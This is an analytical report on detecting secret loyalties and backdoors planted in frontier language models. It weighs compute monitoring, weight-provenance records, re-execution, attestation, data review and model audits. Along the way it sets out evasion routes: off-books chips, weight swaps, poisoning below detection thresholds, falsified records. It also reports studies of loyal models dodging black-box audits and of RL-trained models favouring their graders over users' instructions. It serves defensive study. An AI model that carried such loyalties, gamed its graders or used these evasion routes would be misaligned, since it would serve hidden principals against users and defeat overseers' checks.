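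The table shows how much work 20,000 H100s could do if each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second.

| Work | FLOP | Time on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Example job | 3.6 × 10^19 | 4.5 seconds |
| A hundred RL runs of 1 billion tokens | 8 × 10^22 | 2.8 hours |
| A hundred RL runs of 100 billion tokens | 8 × 10^24 | 12 days |
| Run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold | 10^26 | 145 days |
| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10^26 | 2 years |

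(The example job could not really use all 20,000 chips at once. Its 4.5 seconds show only how small a part of the capacity it needs.)

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI would have finished such a run in about eight days if it had devoted all the computing it used at the end of 2025 to it. Someone with only the unmonitored chips would need almost 90 times as long, and longer if the chips were scattered among many owners or poorly connected. Keeping the unmonitored share to 0.1% would therefore slow down secret frontier training, as intended.

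It would not prevent the example job. In one day, 20,000 chips could run that job more than 19,000 times. In less than two weeks, they could finish the campaign of a hundred RL runs of 100 billion tokens each, the case in which premise 1 would fail. An insider would not have access to all of the world's unmonitored chips, but the example job needs only eight. An overseer would have to account for more than 99.99996% of 20 million chips to leave fewer than eight uncounted.

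Public counts are much less precise than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five chip designers and does not explicitly account for chips no longer in service. In most of its ranges, the high estimate is about twice the low one. It also counts chips on delivery, when they may not yet be installed. At the end of 2025, the equivalent of only 12 to 16 million H100s was probably running, so another 4 to 8 million were between the factory and a working data centre. That gap is 200 to 400 times the 20,000 chips in the AI Futures Project's optimistic case.

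An official register with serial numbers and inspections could be much more accurate than estimates based on company accounts. Concentrated ownership would make it easier to set up. Epoch AI estimates that five large cloud companies held 71% of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that everyone else held the remaining 29%, equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s.

### The weights have to leave and come back

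A rented server is of little use to the insider without a copy of the company's model. Somebody has to copy the weights out of the company's storage before the training job and put the altered version into the system that serves users afterward. Using off-books chips conceals the three-hour job but neither of these transfers.

An insider would probably find it hard to take the job elsewhere. The weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so it has its own reasons to restrict who can copy them. Transferring the example model's 200 gigabytes of weights may also leave records in the storage system, on the company's network and at the provider that receives them. An engineer would have to get past all of these controls and then repeat much of the effort to bring the weights back.

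The objection is weaker when the job runs on the company's own research clusters, where staff already work with copies of its models. The weights need not leave the company, but someone still has to deploy the altered version.

It is also weaker against a senior leader, because large developers routinely copy weights to other companies' data centres. Anthropic runs its models on four makes of chip across several providers. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer their models through services that cloud partners host, where the developer may have no operational control, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Each site needs its own copy of the weights. An executive who ordered one more copy might be asked for a reason, but "another deployment" or "a backup" would be a normal answer.

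Limits on network traffic would not stop the transfer either. Suppose an overseer allowed each rack of servers to send and receive only 10 megabytes a second, to make it hard to train a frontier model across many racks. One full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than a day to send, and ordinary training exchanges updates thousands of times. But the insider has to move the weights only once in each direction. At the same speed, 200 gigabytes of weights would take less than six hours to transfer, and a one-gigabyte LoRA add-on could be sent back in under two minutes.

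Some of the work can be done without a copy of the company's weights. An insider could run trials on a publicly available model, which would keep most of the hundred-run campaign out of the company's records if the results carried over to the company's model. Poisoned training data can also come from outside the company. The 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used would be about two megabytes of text. In both cases, a check for copies of the weights leaving the company would find nothing.

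The tampering affects users only when an altered version of the model goes into service, whichever chips the insider uses. The second half of premise 3 is true, because any plausible register would leave at least eight chips uncounted, but it is less damaging to oversight than it first appears. An overseer doesn't need to find those eight chips if it knows where every copy of the weights is, who can change each copy and which version users receive. A company might have ten models in service, whereas the world's data centres contain some 20 million AI chips. If one of those ten models contained a change that no recorded job explained, investigators would know that something was wrong even if they never found out where the job had run.

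## Tracing a deployed model's weights back to recorded jobs

Premise 4 of the claim is that no part of compute-based oversight links a small job to the model that the company deploys. Weight provenance, a record that connects a model's weights to every job and data set that produced them, would supply that link. An overseer could start from the version that users receive and work backwards. Nearly all of the 456,000 jobs a year in the earlier example would be experiments whose weights never reach a user, so the overseer would only have to account for the rest.

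### A record with a broken link

For each job, the company records hashes of the starting weights, the training data, the code and settings, and the resulting weights. The record can rely on hashes because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

Two rules link these entries into a chain. A job may start only from weights that an earlier entry lists as its result, or from the random weights used to begin pretraining. The machines that serve users may load only weights that can be traced through the entries back to those random weights.

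Suppose a company makes a model in three declared jobs. The hashes here are cut to four characters.

| Job | Starting weights | Data | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random, from a saved seed | 18e0 | 4f1c |
| Reinforcement learning | 4f1c | b2d9 | a07e |
| Safety fine-tuning | a07e | 66f3 | 93b5 |

An insider copies the finished model (hash 93b5) to eight unregistered chips, runs the example job there and brings back altered weights with the hash d62a. A serving machine given the file computes its hash, finds no recorded job that produced it and does not load it. The overseer now knows that the weights have no recorded history, but not who made them or what the model learned.

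The insider could try to repair the chain by changing the third job's recorded result to d62a. Anyone with an earlier copy of the entry could detect the change, and so could anyone who repeated the job, because safety fine-tuning on the recorded data gives 93b5. The insider could instead add a fourth job with harmless data, but repeating that job would not produce d62a. Altering the weights before the safety fine-tuning would only move the break earlier in the chain, because the third job would then start from weights that no earlier recorded job had produced.

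If the record is complete, the insider's only alternative to breaking the chain is to declare the fourth job truthfully. The serving machines would then accept the model, but the 60,000 conversations that changed it would be in the record for an auditor to read.

The record has to cover conversions as well as training. Companies often compress a model's weights before serving it, or merge a LoRA add-on into them, and either step changes the hash. If the company left these conversions out, every legitimate model that had been converted would appear to have a broken chain of records, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warning. Conversions involve no training, so repeating them to check the record takes little compute.

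For synthetic data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend also recording which model generated each example, because a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's seemingly unrelated text when the two share a base model. The hash identifies the text the student was trained on, but an investigator would also need to know which model generated it.

### Why it helps that the job is small

An overseer can confirm an entry by running the job again from the recorded starting weights and comparing the results. The example job's small size hides it from a compute monitor but also makes it easy to repeat. Repeating it takes 25 chip-hours, or about $50 at $2 an hour, whereas repeating a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) observes that a government that repeated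 every run in full would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

Overseers can therefore only sample the large runs. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint after each of 1,000 equal segments of a 10^26 FLOP run, and an overseer repeats ten segments chosen at random. If an insider tampered with 100 segments, the overseer has a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. If the insider tampered with only one, the chance is 1%. Repeating the ten segments would cost about $1.4 million, enough to repeat the example job almost 28,000 times. An overseer can repeat a small job in full, so an insider who falsified part of one could not rely on that part going unchecked.

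Small jobs also ease the storage problem. Banerjee and Aarne consider recording the weights, gradients (the computed corrections to the weights), random seeds and data batches at every training step, and warn that this would probably create a major bottleneck. The example model's weights take up 200 gigabytes, so saving them at every step of a million-step pretraining run would take 200 million gigabytes. For a job the overseer can repeat, the company only has to keep the starting state, data, code and result, since repeating the job recreates everything in between.

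Only some post-training has this advantage. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, repeating everything reported for R1 would cost $294,000, which a regulator could afford for an important release. But a reinforcement learning run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours, and an overseer would have to check samples of it, as with pretraining.

An insider would then have a reason to tamper with a large run instead of running a separate small job. Later training might erode the change, but the overseer will probably not re-execute the affected segment. A sensible rule would be to re-execute every small job in a deployed model's history and to sample the large ones as heavily as the budget allows.

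### What makes a job repeatable

Training uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data, so the company has to save the seeds that generate them. Even with the same seeds, results can differ, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. If a chip keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Thousands of parts of a chip add their results in whatever order they finish, so an honest company can repeat a job exactly and still get slightly different weights, which have an entirely different hash.

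Developers can force the additions into a fixed order, but this slows the chip down. The published measurements are for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. *DASH* (2026) reports that in FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for this step, repeatable arithmetic cuts the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. A better schedule made the repeatable version up to 1.28 times faster. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) puts the loss at up to 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4.

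Achanta removes most of the penalty by rounding every contribution to a common grid before adding, so that the contributions behave like whole numbers and give the same total in any order. On one Nvidia H100, this repeatable backward pass was up to 1.84 times faster than the repeatable versions of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, and slightly faster than the best non-repeatable version. A job on eight chips must also combine results between chips repeatably, and a single-chip test cannot show that it does.

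The overhead for a whole training run depends on how much of its time goes to the backward pass of attention. If that were a fifth, a 37.9% loss of speed there would lengthen the run by about 12%, adding about $17 million to the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP. Even if the example job slowed down by 37.9% throughout, it would take 40 chip-hours instead of 25 and cost only $30 more. A company could therefore insist on exact repeatability for small jobs long before it was willing to pay for it in pretraining.

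The overseer can instead accept a result that is close enough. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the repeated weights and the reported ones, then divide it by the average distance that the two sets of weights moved from their starting point. The overseer bases the tolerance on how much honest runs differ. But a small, deliberate change to the weights could fall within the tolerance, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot detect backdoors of this kind. If training were exactly repeatable, any difference would count as a mismatch.

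Re-execution also requires suitable hardware, the original data and the weights. Choi and colleagues note that an outsider may be unable to obtain a developer's proprietary chips. They suggest asking the developer to rerun a doubtful segment of training with more frequent checkpoints, then dividing it again until a piece is small enough to verify independently.

Reinforcement learning is harder to trace because the model produces its own training data during training. A company would have to save the model's attempts, their scores and any replies from outside tools, since a website may give a different answer next month. An overseer could then repeat the weight updates from the saved attempts, and separately check whether the recorded model would have produced those attempts. This takes more records than fine-tuning does. They must include the program that scored the attempts, because the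 questions put to the model could look innocent even if that program gave higher scores to answers that helped one executive.

### Checking long runs by sample

Choi and colleagues developed the main early method for sampling, called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training, and the verifier tests whether the data and code produced those checkpoints. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, so one test looks for this improvement on the data that supposedly produced each checkpoint. A checkpoint that doesn't show it is suspect.

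Another test stops a developer from inventing a data set that would lead to the finished weights. The developer has to derive the order of the training examples from a hash of the whole data set, so changing one example reshuffles all of them. The developer cannot choose data to fit a known sequence of weights, because any change to the data changes the training order and therefore the weights.

Choi and colleagues tested these methods on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. The new tests used 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any re-execution. They detected two training runs that the researchers had spliced together and fake checkpoints calculated to fill in between real ones.

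The results were weaker for hidden extra data, which is what a secret loyalty would involve. The memorization test did not detect it, because a verifier cannot test a model on examples that nobody has disclosed. Re-execution revealed the additions, even when the researchers had added only 5% foreign data to one segment. The weights had also moved unusually far in that segment, so the verifier could see which segment to check. But leaving out some declared data at the same time could suppress this sign, and Choi and colleagues say their defences would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

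A backdoor can require much less than 5% of a segment's data. Each segment in the GPT-2 experiment contained about 490 million tokens, so the 420,000 poisoned tokens that Souly and colleagues used would be less than 0.1% of one. Choi and colleagues state that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the method does not apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody can fix the order of the data in advance, and that it requires disclosing data, weights and code, which raises security concerns.

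*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) addresses backdoors directly. In its method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, an auditor repeats individual training steps while the job is still running. To save time, the auditor updates only the model's last layer or layers and compares those with the trainer's version. The check was sometimes three times faster than the training step.

They fine-tuned four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and poisoned at least 10% of the examples in a batch. Checking the last layer revealed 10% poisoning in most of the models. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 showed a clear difference only at 50%, though including a few more layers helped. At 10% poisoning, a trigger that made the models refuse legitimate requests worked 16% to 56% of the time, so the auditor was looking for a backdoor that already worked in some cases.

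Seddik and colleagues did not test smaller shares, and the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study were so sparse that most batches would probably have contained none. The method is also poorly suited to LoRA, which does not normally change the layers the auditor checks, and it requires the trainer and auditor to use identical hardware. Its accuracy fell when the auditor checked several steps at once.

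For the example job, an overseer would have little reason to take this shortcut, because repeating the whole job takes so little compute. The shortcut is more valuable inside a company, where a colleague could check steps at random and stop a poisoned job before it finished. The experiments used small models, so they don't establish how well the shortcut would work on a leading one. Seddik and colleagues also list pretraining and reinforcement learning among the cases that still need testing.

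### Attested training and loading

Both methods require someone to repeat part of the training on trusted hardware. Newer work tries to do this on the developer's own premises, in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that it also supports attestation, which lets an outsider verify from a hash that a particular program is running inside genuine protected hardware.

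Most widely available trusted execution environments are built into ordinary processors, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* says that training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical. The paper's system keeps the model's state and the checking program in the protected environment, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary AI chip, and repeats a random sample of them to check that the chip's results are correct.

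*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning by a company that the customer doesn't trust. While the job runs, the company sends the customer hashes of the job's intermediate states. These divide the job into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The customer later picks blocks at random, and protected hardware repeats them and compares the results. The company cannot prepare for the check, because it committed to the hashes before it knew which blocks the customer would choose.

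Jin and colleagues tested the system with several open-source models, and they report low overhead. Purely cryptographic proofs would require less trust in hardware, but Jin and colleagues cite one system that took up to 15 extra minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model. Ansari judges that cryptographic proof of training still needs research and development.

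The system suits a bank that wants to check that it got the fine-tuning it paid for. The bank supplies the data and can trust them. If a company's own leaders want to train a loyalty into the model, they supply the data, and even a perfect check would only confirm that the company trained the model on what they chose. The method also starts from a published hash of the original model and assumes that model is trustworthy, although someone may have tampered with it earlier.

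Attestation could be more useful when the company loads the model. In April 2026, Ansari described protected computing on AI chips as limited to one chip at a time, which ruled out most large models. The later *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that extends across several chips and encrypts the links between them. A remote party verifies the main processor and the AI chips, and the chips release the session keys only if verification succeeds.

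An overseer could use this to enforce the rule about complete histories. The serving machine would have to run an approved loading program that hashes the weights, looks up the hash in the record and rejects any file without a complete history. Attestation would show the overseer that the machine was running this program unmodified. At two gigabytes a second, hashing the example model would take less than two minutes. A protected server with eight chips might also run the example job, although that would not help with training runs that need thousands of chips.

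Ansari cautions that researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's SGX, an earlier form of protected hardware, and that attackers can also extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. A company physically holds its servers and has plenty of time to try such attacks. Ansari argues that the realistic standard is hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because nobody can build tamper-proof hardware.

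A digital signature is simpler and already common in software. It shows that someone with a particular key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. This would stop an engineer without the key from replacing a model, but the signature contains no information about how the company trained it, so a model with no training records can still have a valid signature. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that several people approve each deployment, that someone independent confirm that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint, and that a log record who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it was supposed to behave.

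### Forethought's order of defence

Forethought's January 2026 note on preventing catastrophic data poisoning sets out which of these protections matter most. It describes three situations, which it calls Plans A, B and C.

| Protection | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can swap a widely deployed model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
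| A tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

The author suspects that leading AI companies were in Plan C at the time of writing. In that situation, an attacker does not need subtle poisoning and would probably find it easiest to openly fine-tune or prompt a model for loyalty, then substitute it for the version that passed the audit. The example job is an attack of this kind. The author calls this purely an information security problem, because better audits cannot help if nobody audits the model that users receive.

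Preventing swaps is therefore the first defence. It requires the provenance system's final check, when a model is loaded, but not a complete history of the training data. A company could adopt it fairly quickly by keeping a list of approved hashes, and later require a full provenance chain for every model on the list.

Under Plan B, an insider would have to corrupt the model before it was audited. Forethought doubts that audits alone can reliably catch this and treats Plan B as a temporary measure. Under Plan A, the company could filter the data before training or use the saved data to direct its audits. Forethought thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time such attacks could be truly catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the engineering by then. Forethought calls this a rough research note and only suspects that its description of current practice is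 right. But the order is persuasive, because swapping a model takes the least effort and the loading check requires the least new infrastructure.

*Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post on LessWrong, is similarly optimistic about the technology. It expects the main bottleneck to be making people aware of the countermeasures, planning them and implementing them. Banerjee and Aarne are less optimistic about implementation. They say many of the measures slow staff down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

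xAI's promises after the South Africa incident concerned Grok's system prompts. A similar promise about weights would be more valuable, but its wording would matter a great deal. A central log of training jobs would help an investigator after an incident. It would not prevent a swap unless the serving machines consulted it, and it would not restrain executives who could exempt a job from it.

### What a complete record misses

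Tracing weights back to recorded jobs cannot by itself detect harmful data inside an approved job. If an insider slips the 60,000 conversations into a planned fine-tuning run and the company records them with the rest of the data, re-execution will reproduce the weights exactly. An auditor can search the recorded conversations later, but somebody still has to recognise them as harmful.

The same is true when leaders approve the change. They can describe the job as an improvement in tone, sign the result and deploy it with a perfect provenance record. Contrary to premise 4, that record links the job to the model, and it establishes the date, the data and the names of those who approved. A whistleblower or a court could make good use of the record, but it would not alert anyone by itself.

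A company can alter the system prompt, the tools that the model may use or the documents that it consults without changing any hash of the weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a new system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, so a model that behaved well in every test might behave differently once deployed. The loading program could also check the hashes of the company's own prompts and tool settings, but not of text that customers supply.

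A more basic problem is that the software that writes the entries might be compromised and hash a clean data set while the chips train on another. Re-execution would catch this, because the clean data would not produce the recorded weights. It would not catch software that kept one history for the company's engineers and another for an inspector, if each was consistent. To prevent this, each new entry can include the hash of the one before it, so that altering an old entry changes all the later ones. An outsider who has kept a recent hash can then tell whether anyone has changed the earlier entries.

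A company could keep a model out of the record by answering certain customers from a server without the approved loading program, or by using a loyal model only for its own research. The loading rule therefore has to cover internal servers as well as public ones, and an overseer needs some way to confirm that users' requests go only to machines that follow it. For models already in use when the record began, the overseer has to accept the weights in the first entry on trust. This gap remains until the company replaces those models with ones pretrained under the new rules.

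### Who has to hold the record

The company can run the whole system itself to guard against tampering by an engineer, provided that the engineer cannot edit the record of jobs, sign models alone or change the program that loads them. Guarding against tampering by the company's leaders requires an outsider, and what the outsider must do depends on the kind of tampering.

| Tampering | If the company alone keeps the record | What an outsider would have to do |
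|---|---|---|
| An engineer swaps the deployed model | The loading check can stop it | Nothing essential |
| Leaders order a swap | They can add a false entry or bypass the check | Hold the hashes, verify the loading program and repeat small jobs |
| Leaders approve a job with harmful data | The chain is complete | Examine the data and test the model |
| Leaders change a prompt or tool | The hash of the weights stays the same | Hold hashes of these too, and read them |
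| Someone falsifies the recorder | Staff may see only the false version | Keep earlier hashes and repeat jobs on independent hardware |

The record takes little storage. If each of 456,000 jobs a year produced five 32-byte hashes, the outsider would receive about 73 megabytes a year and learn nothing about the data or the weights. The company would have to send the hashes as it ran each job, because a record delivered at the end of the year could have been made up then. A regulator, an external auditor or even a rival could keep a copy.

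Checking the record is more intrusive. The outsider has to choose which jobs to repeat, because the company could otherwise avoid an incriminating one. Repeating a job requires its actual data and weights, which developers guard closely. Choi and colleagues propose repeating the jobs on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The company would supply the full files only for the check, and the outsider would compare them with the hashes already on deposit. For a job the size of the example, the cluster could be a single server with eight chips, used for about three hours.

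An executive who wanted to swap a model under this arrangement would need the outside holder's cooperation, or a way to serve users from machines the holder did not know about. Premise 4 therefore fairly describes companies still in Plan C, but it is not a permanent limit on oversight. Researchers have tested the parts separately, and have tested the replay methods of Choi and Seddik only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Rerunning a small job on a much larger model raises mainly engineering problems, such as making arithmetic repeatable across several chips. Persuading a company's leaders to deposit a record that could incriminate them is likely to be harder, and would probably take a law or a demanding customer.

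## Inspecting the training data and the finished model

An investigator can use a provenance record to find the data and checkpoints behind a deployed model, but not to tell whether they contain a loyalty. Auditors can look for a loyalty by questioning the finished model, reading the data or examining the model's internal activity.

### Questioning the model

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) tested how well auditors can find a loyalty by talking to a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on synthetic conversations to give them the narrow loyalty to a politician described earlier. In new conversations that met the loyalty's conditions, all three models encouraged extreme acts about 70% of the time. The models did so in at most 2.5% of conversations with users who did not hold extreme views, and in at most 1%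 of conversations where the acts would have helped a different politician.

The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They repeated the audits at five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any fixed technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
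| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty, but not the principal | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 17% |
| 5 | Both | Not comparable, as the auditor already knew the answer |

The auditor used five fixed techniques: asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of its private notes, dropping the chat format and having it continue a text, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique had ten prompts, and the researchers collected three answers to each prompt, so every rate comes from 30 answers. At the first three levels, none of the 1,350 answers from the three models revealed the loyalty. At the fourth level, the highest rate was 5 out of 30, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

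That 17% is a rate per answer, so an auditor who asks many times might do better. Across all five techniques at the fourth level, each model revealed its loyalty in at least 5 of 150 answers, and one convincing admission could start an investigation. But an auditor would struggle to know which admissions to believe, because models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden objectives. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the audits, and Lamerton and Roger confirmed only 71 of them by hand. They could tell real admissions from false ones because they had trained the loyalty themselves, whereas a real auditor would have to decide without knowing what loyalty, if any, the model had.

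The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor in which an AI agent invents scenarios and holds long conversations with the model. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level. Petri could not reliably separate loyal models from untrained ones until the researchers gave it both the principal and the condition. The loyalty then appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations. Even then, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, because the agent pressed it with extreme requests. Controls helped with this problem. When the agent repeated the audit of the 7-billion-parameter model using four other politicians' names, the real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores.

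These samples are small, and finding nothing in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. Petri may also have missed the loyalty partly because the model showed it less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more reliable, which would make it more dangerous but also easier to confirm once an auditor had found the right conditions. Their results do not cover broad loyalties, which would have more occasions to appear.

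### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the data. They trained three more models on mixtures in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data was harmful and the rest was ordinary conversation. They then asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each mixture were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the conversations rated 5, five of seven were harmful in the 12.5% mixture, three of five in the 6.25% mixture and one of three in the 3.125% mixture.

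One hit in three could be enough, since the two false alarms take a reviewer only a few minutes to read. In the true hit, an assistant urges violence on behalf of a named politician, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for training a model on that. (Safety training data also contain violent requests, but normally with refusals.) The conversation also identifies the principal and shows what activates the loyalty. An auditor who began at level 1 would move straight to level 5, where questioning the model starts to work.

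An AI model could read all of the training data at low cost. Reading takes a third as much computing per token as training, so a model the size of the example model could read all 60 million tokens of the example job in about eight chip-hours, for $17. Reading a dataset as large as the one DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 would take about 600 chip-hours and cost $1,200.

Suppose an insider hides 1,000 harmful conversations among 800,000. A person who read 100 at random would have a 12% chance of seeing one or more of them. In Lamerton and Roger's samples, the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40% of the harmful conversations and 2% of the ordinary ones. At those rates, it would give that rating to about 400 harmful conversations and 16,000 harmless ones, and a person who read 100 of these at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing a harmful one. The rates are rough because they come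 from only about 300 conversations, but the example shows how a weak filter can make human review practical.

Data review fails if the auditor does not get the real data. A company's leaders could hand over a cleaned copy, which only a provenance record and rerunning the training would expose. Review can also fail when each example looks harmless on its own. An insider who wanted a model to give slightly favourable advice about one executive could train it on thousands of individually defensible answers. A reviewer would have to compare how the whole set treats that executive with how it treats others. In the hardest cases, the text has no visible connection to the trait it teaches, as when a student model picks up a teacher's misalignment from sequences of numbers. Lamerton and Roger warn that such methods might evade data monitoring entirely. In its 2026 ICML abstract, *Narrow Secret Loyalty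 Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes data monitoring and examination of a model's internals as likely necessary complements to questioning the model.

### Giving an auditor the data and both models

An auditor can detect some tampering only by using the training data to decide what to ask the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) introduces an AI agent that does this. The agent is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, where a customer might upload data that secretly removes the model's safeguards.

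The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, received the training data and the model from before and after the job. It could question both versions, write and run code, get other AI models to summarise the whole data set, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt that test, for instance by adding a phrase to every request if the data suggested that the phrase worked as a trigger. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

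Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits on each of 13 fine-tuned models, eight malicious and five harmless. None of the malicious data sets contained examples that ordinary content filters would catch. With every tool available, the agent detected the malicious models in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%) and raised one false alarm in 100 audits of the harmless models (1%).

| What the agent could use | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
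|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and an adapted test | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The low figure for questions alone fits Lamerton and Roger's finding that an auditor who doesn't know where to look learns little from conversation with a model, even with an earlier version for comparison. The agent caught every kind of attack at least some of the time, including data in which only 1% of the examples were malicious and data written in a cipher that the agent had to work out. It did worst on the number sequences.

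More tools did not always help. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the agent with every tool detected only 6.2% of the malicious jobs, because it had given a harmless job a high score. Some of its suspicions about harmless jobs were reasonable, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A second agent that reviewed the reports of ten other agents detected 49.4% with no false alarms, using only the data and questions.

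A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for checking every job at a large company. The 456,000 jobs a year in the earlier example would produce about 4,560 false alarms. Checking only changes to deployed models would mean 520 audits a year and about five false alarms. If one of those 520 changes were malicious, roughly one alarm in ten would be real, which investigators could manage. The insider who made it would still have a 44% chance of escaping detection.

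However, these attacks made models comply with harmful requests, and the agent scored them on that basis. A model could refuse all 330 requests in the test and still favour an executive. Someone could instruct the agent to look for loyalty instead, but Egler and colleagues did not test this. They also assumed that the model was harmless before the fine-tuning.

### Looking at a model's internals

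White-box audits use the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Their main advantage is that the activations might reveal a loyalty that the model's answers don't.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known demonstration, an auditing game. One team trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score AI answers. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Lamerton and Roger add that direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

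One of the successful methods used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable subject or idea, so an investigator can look for features that are active for no obvious reason, such as one for a certain politician that responds during a conversation about tax software. The method needs the model's weights, a good deal of computing to train the autoencoder, and people or AI systems to interpret the features.

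The investigators in the game knew that something was wrong with the model. As Egler and colleagues point out, false alarms do not matter in such a game, but an auditor of a deployed model has to consider that there may be nothing to find.

Linear probes are simpler. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a set level. The probes that detected sleeper agents in 2024 worked this way. To build one, an auditor needs access to the model's internals and examples of the difference the probe should detect. Because the probe detects when a model is about to misbehave, it can go through an entire audit without raising an alarm if nobody supplies the trigger. A company could avoid this problem by running the probe on real conversations after release, where the trigger would eventually appear, as long as the people who might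 have inserted the loyalty could not switch the probe off. Lamerton and Roger suggest using their models to test white-box methods, since it is still unknown whether methods that work against simple backdoors also work against loyalties.

### Comparing a model before and after a job

An auditor who has an earlier checkpoint can narrow the search to what a training job changed. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones is easy, but it produces billions of small differences, and the auditor can't tell from them what the model learned. Comparing the two models' answers is more informative if the auditor asks the right questions. On ordinary conversations, the predictions of Lamerton and Roger's three main models differed from those of the originals by an average of less than 0.006 nats per token, where zero means identical. An auditor who compared everyday answers would have seen almost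 no difference.

Comparing the internals of the two versions of the model could help detect loyalties that ordinary questions do not activate. An auditor can describe both versions using the same set of features, then look for features that have appeared or changed roles. Egler and colleagues suggest giving their agent this ability, along with probes.

Comparing a series of checkpoints can also show when a tendency developed. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has worked with OpenAI on such comparisons. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that as RL progressed, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. The researchers were studying a side effect of training, but a loyalty audit would need a similar measurement of whose preferences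 a model follows.

All these comparisons need a trusted earlier checkpoint. If an insider added a loyalty during the RL in the previous section's three-job example, comparing the model before and after safety fine-tuning would not reveal it, because both versions would have it. The auditor would have to work back through the recorded checkpoints, comparing each with the one before. Even that would not help with a loyalty from poisoned pretraining data, since the only earlier version is a set of random weights. The method is therefore best suited to tampering done in a late, separate job like the example, which is also the kind that compute records are worst at revealing.

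### Whether a loyalty is easier to find than accidental misalignment

Unlike accidental misalignment, a secret loyalty has a principal, the person or organisation the model secretly serves. Few people or organisations are both able to tamper with a leading model and likely to want to, so an auditor can list them and test the model for loyalty to each. A list of hostile governments, senior officials and the company's own executives might have 25 names. Adding every employee with access to the training systems might bring it to 2,000.

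Lamerton and Roger's results give this argument some support. With the fixed techniques, knowing the condition but not the principal led to no detections, while knowing the principal led to several. The list of possible principals is especially short for a company's leadership, which is otherwise the hardest case, and the chief executive would be an obvious first name to try.

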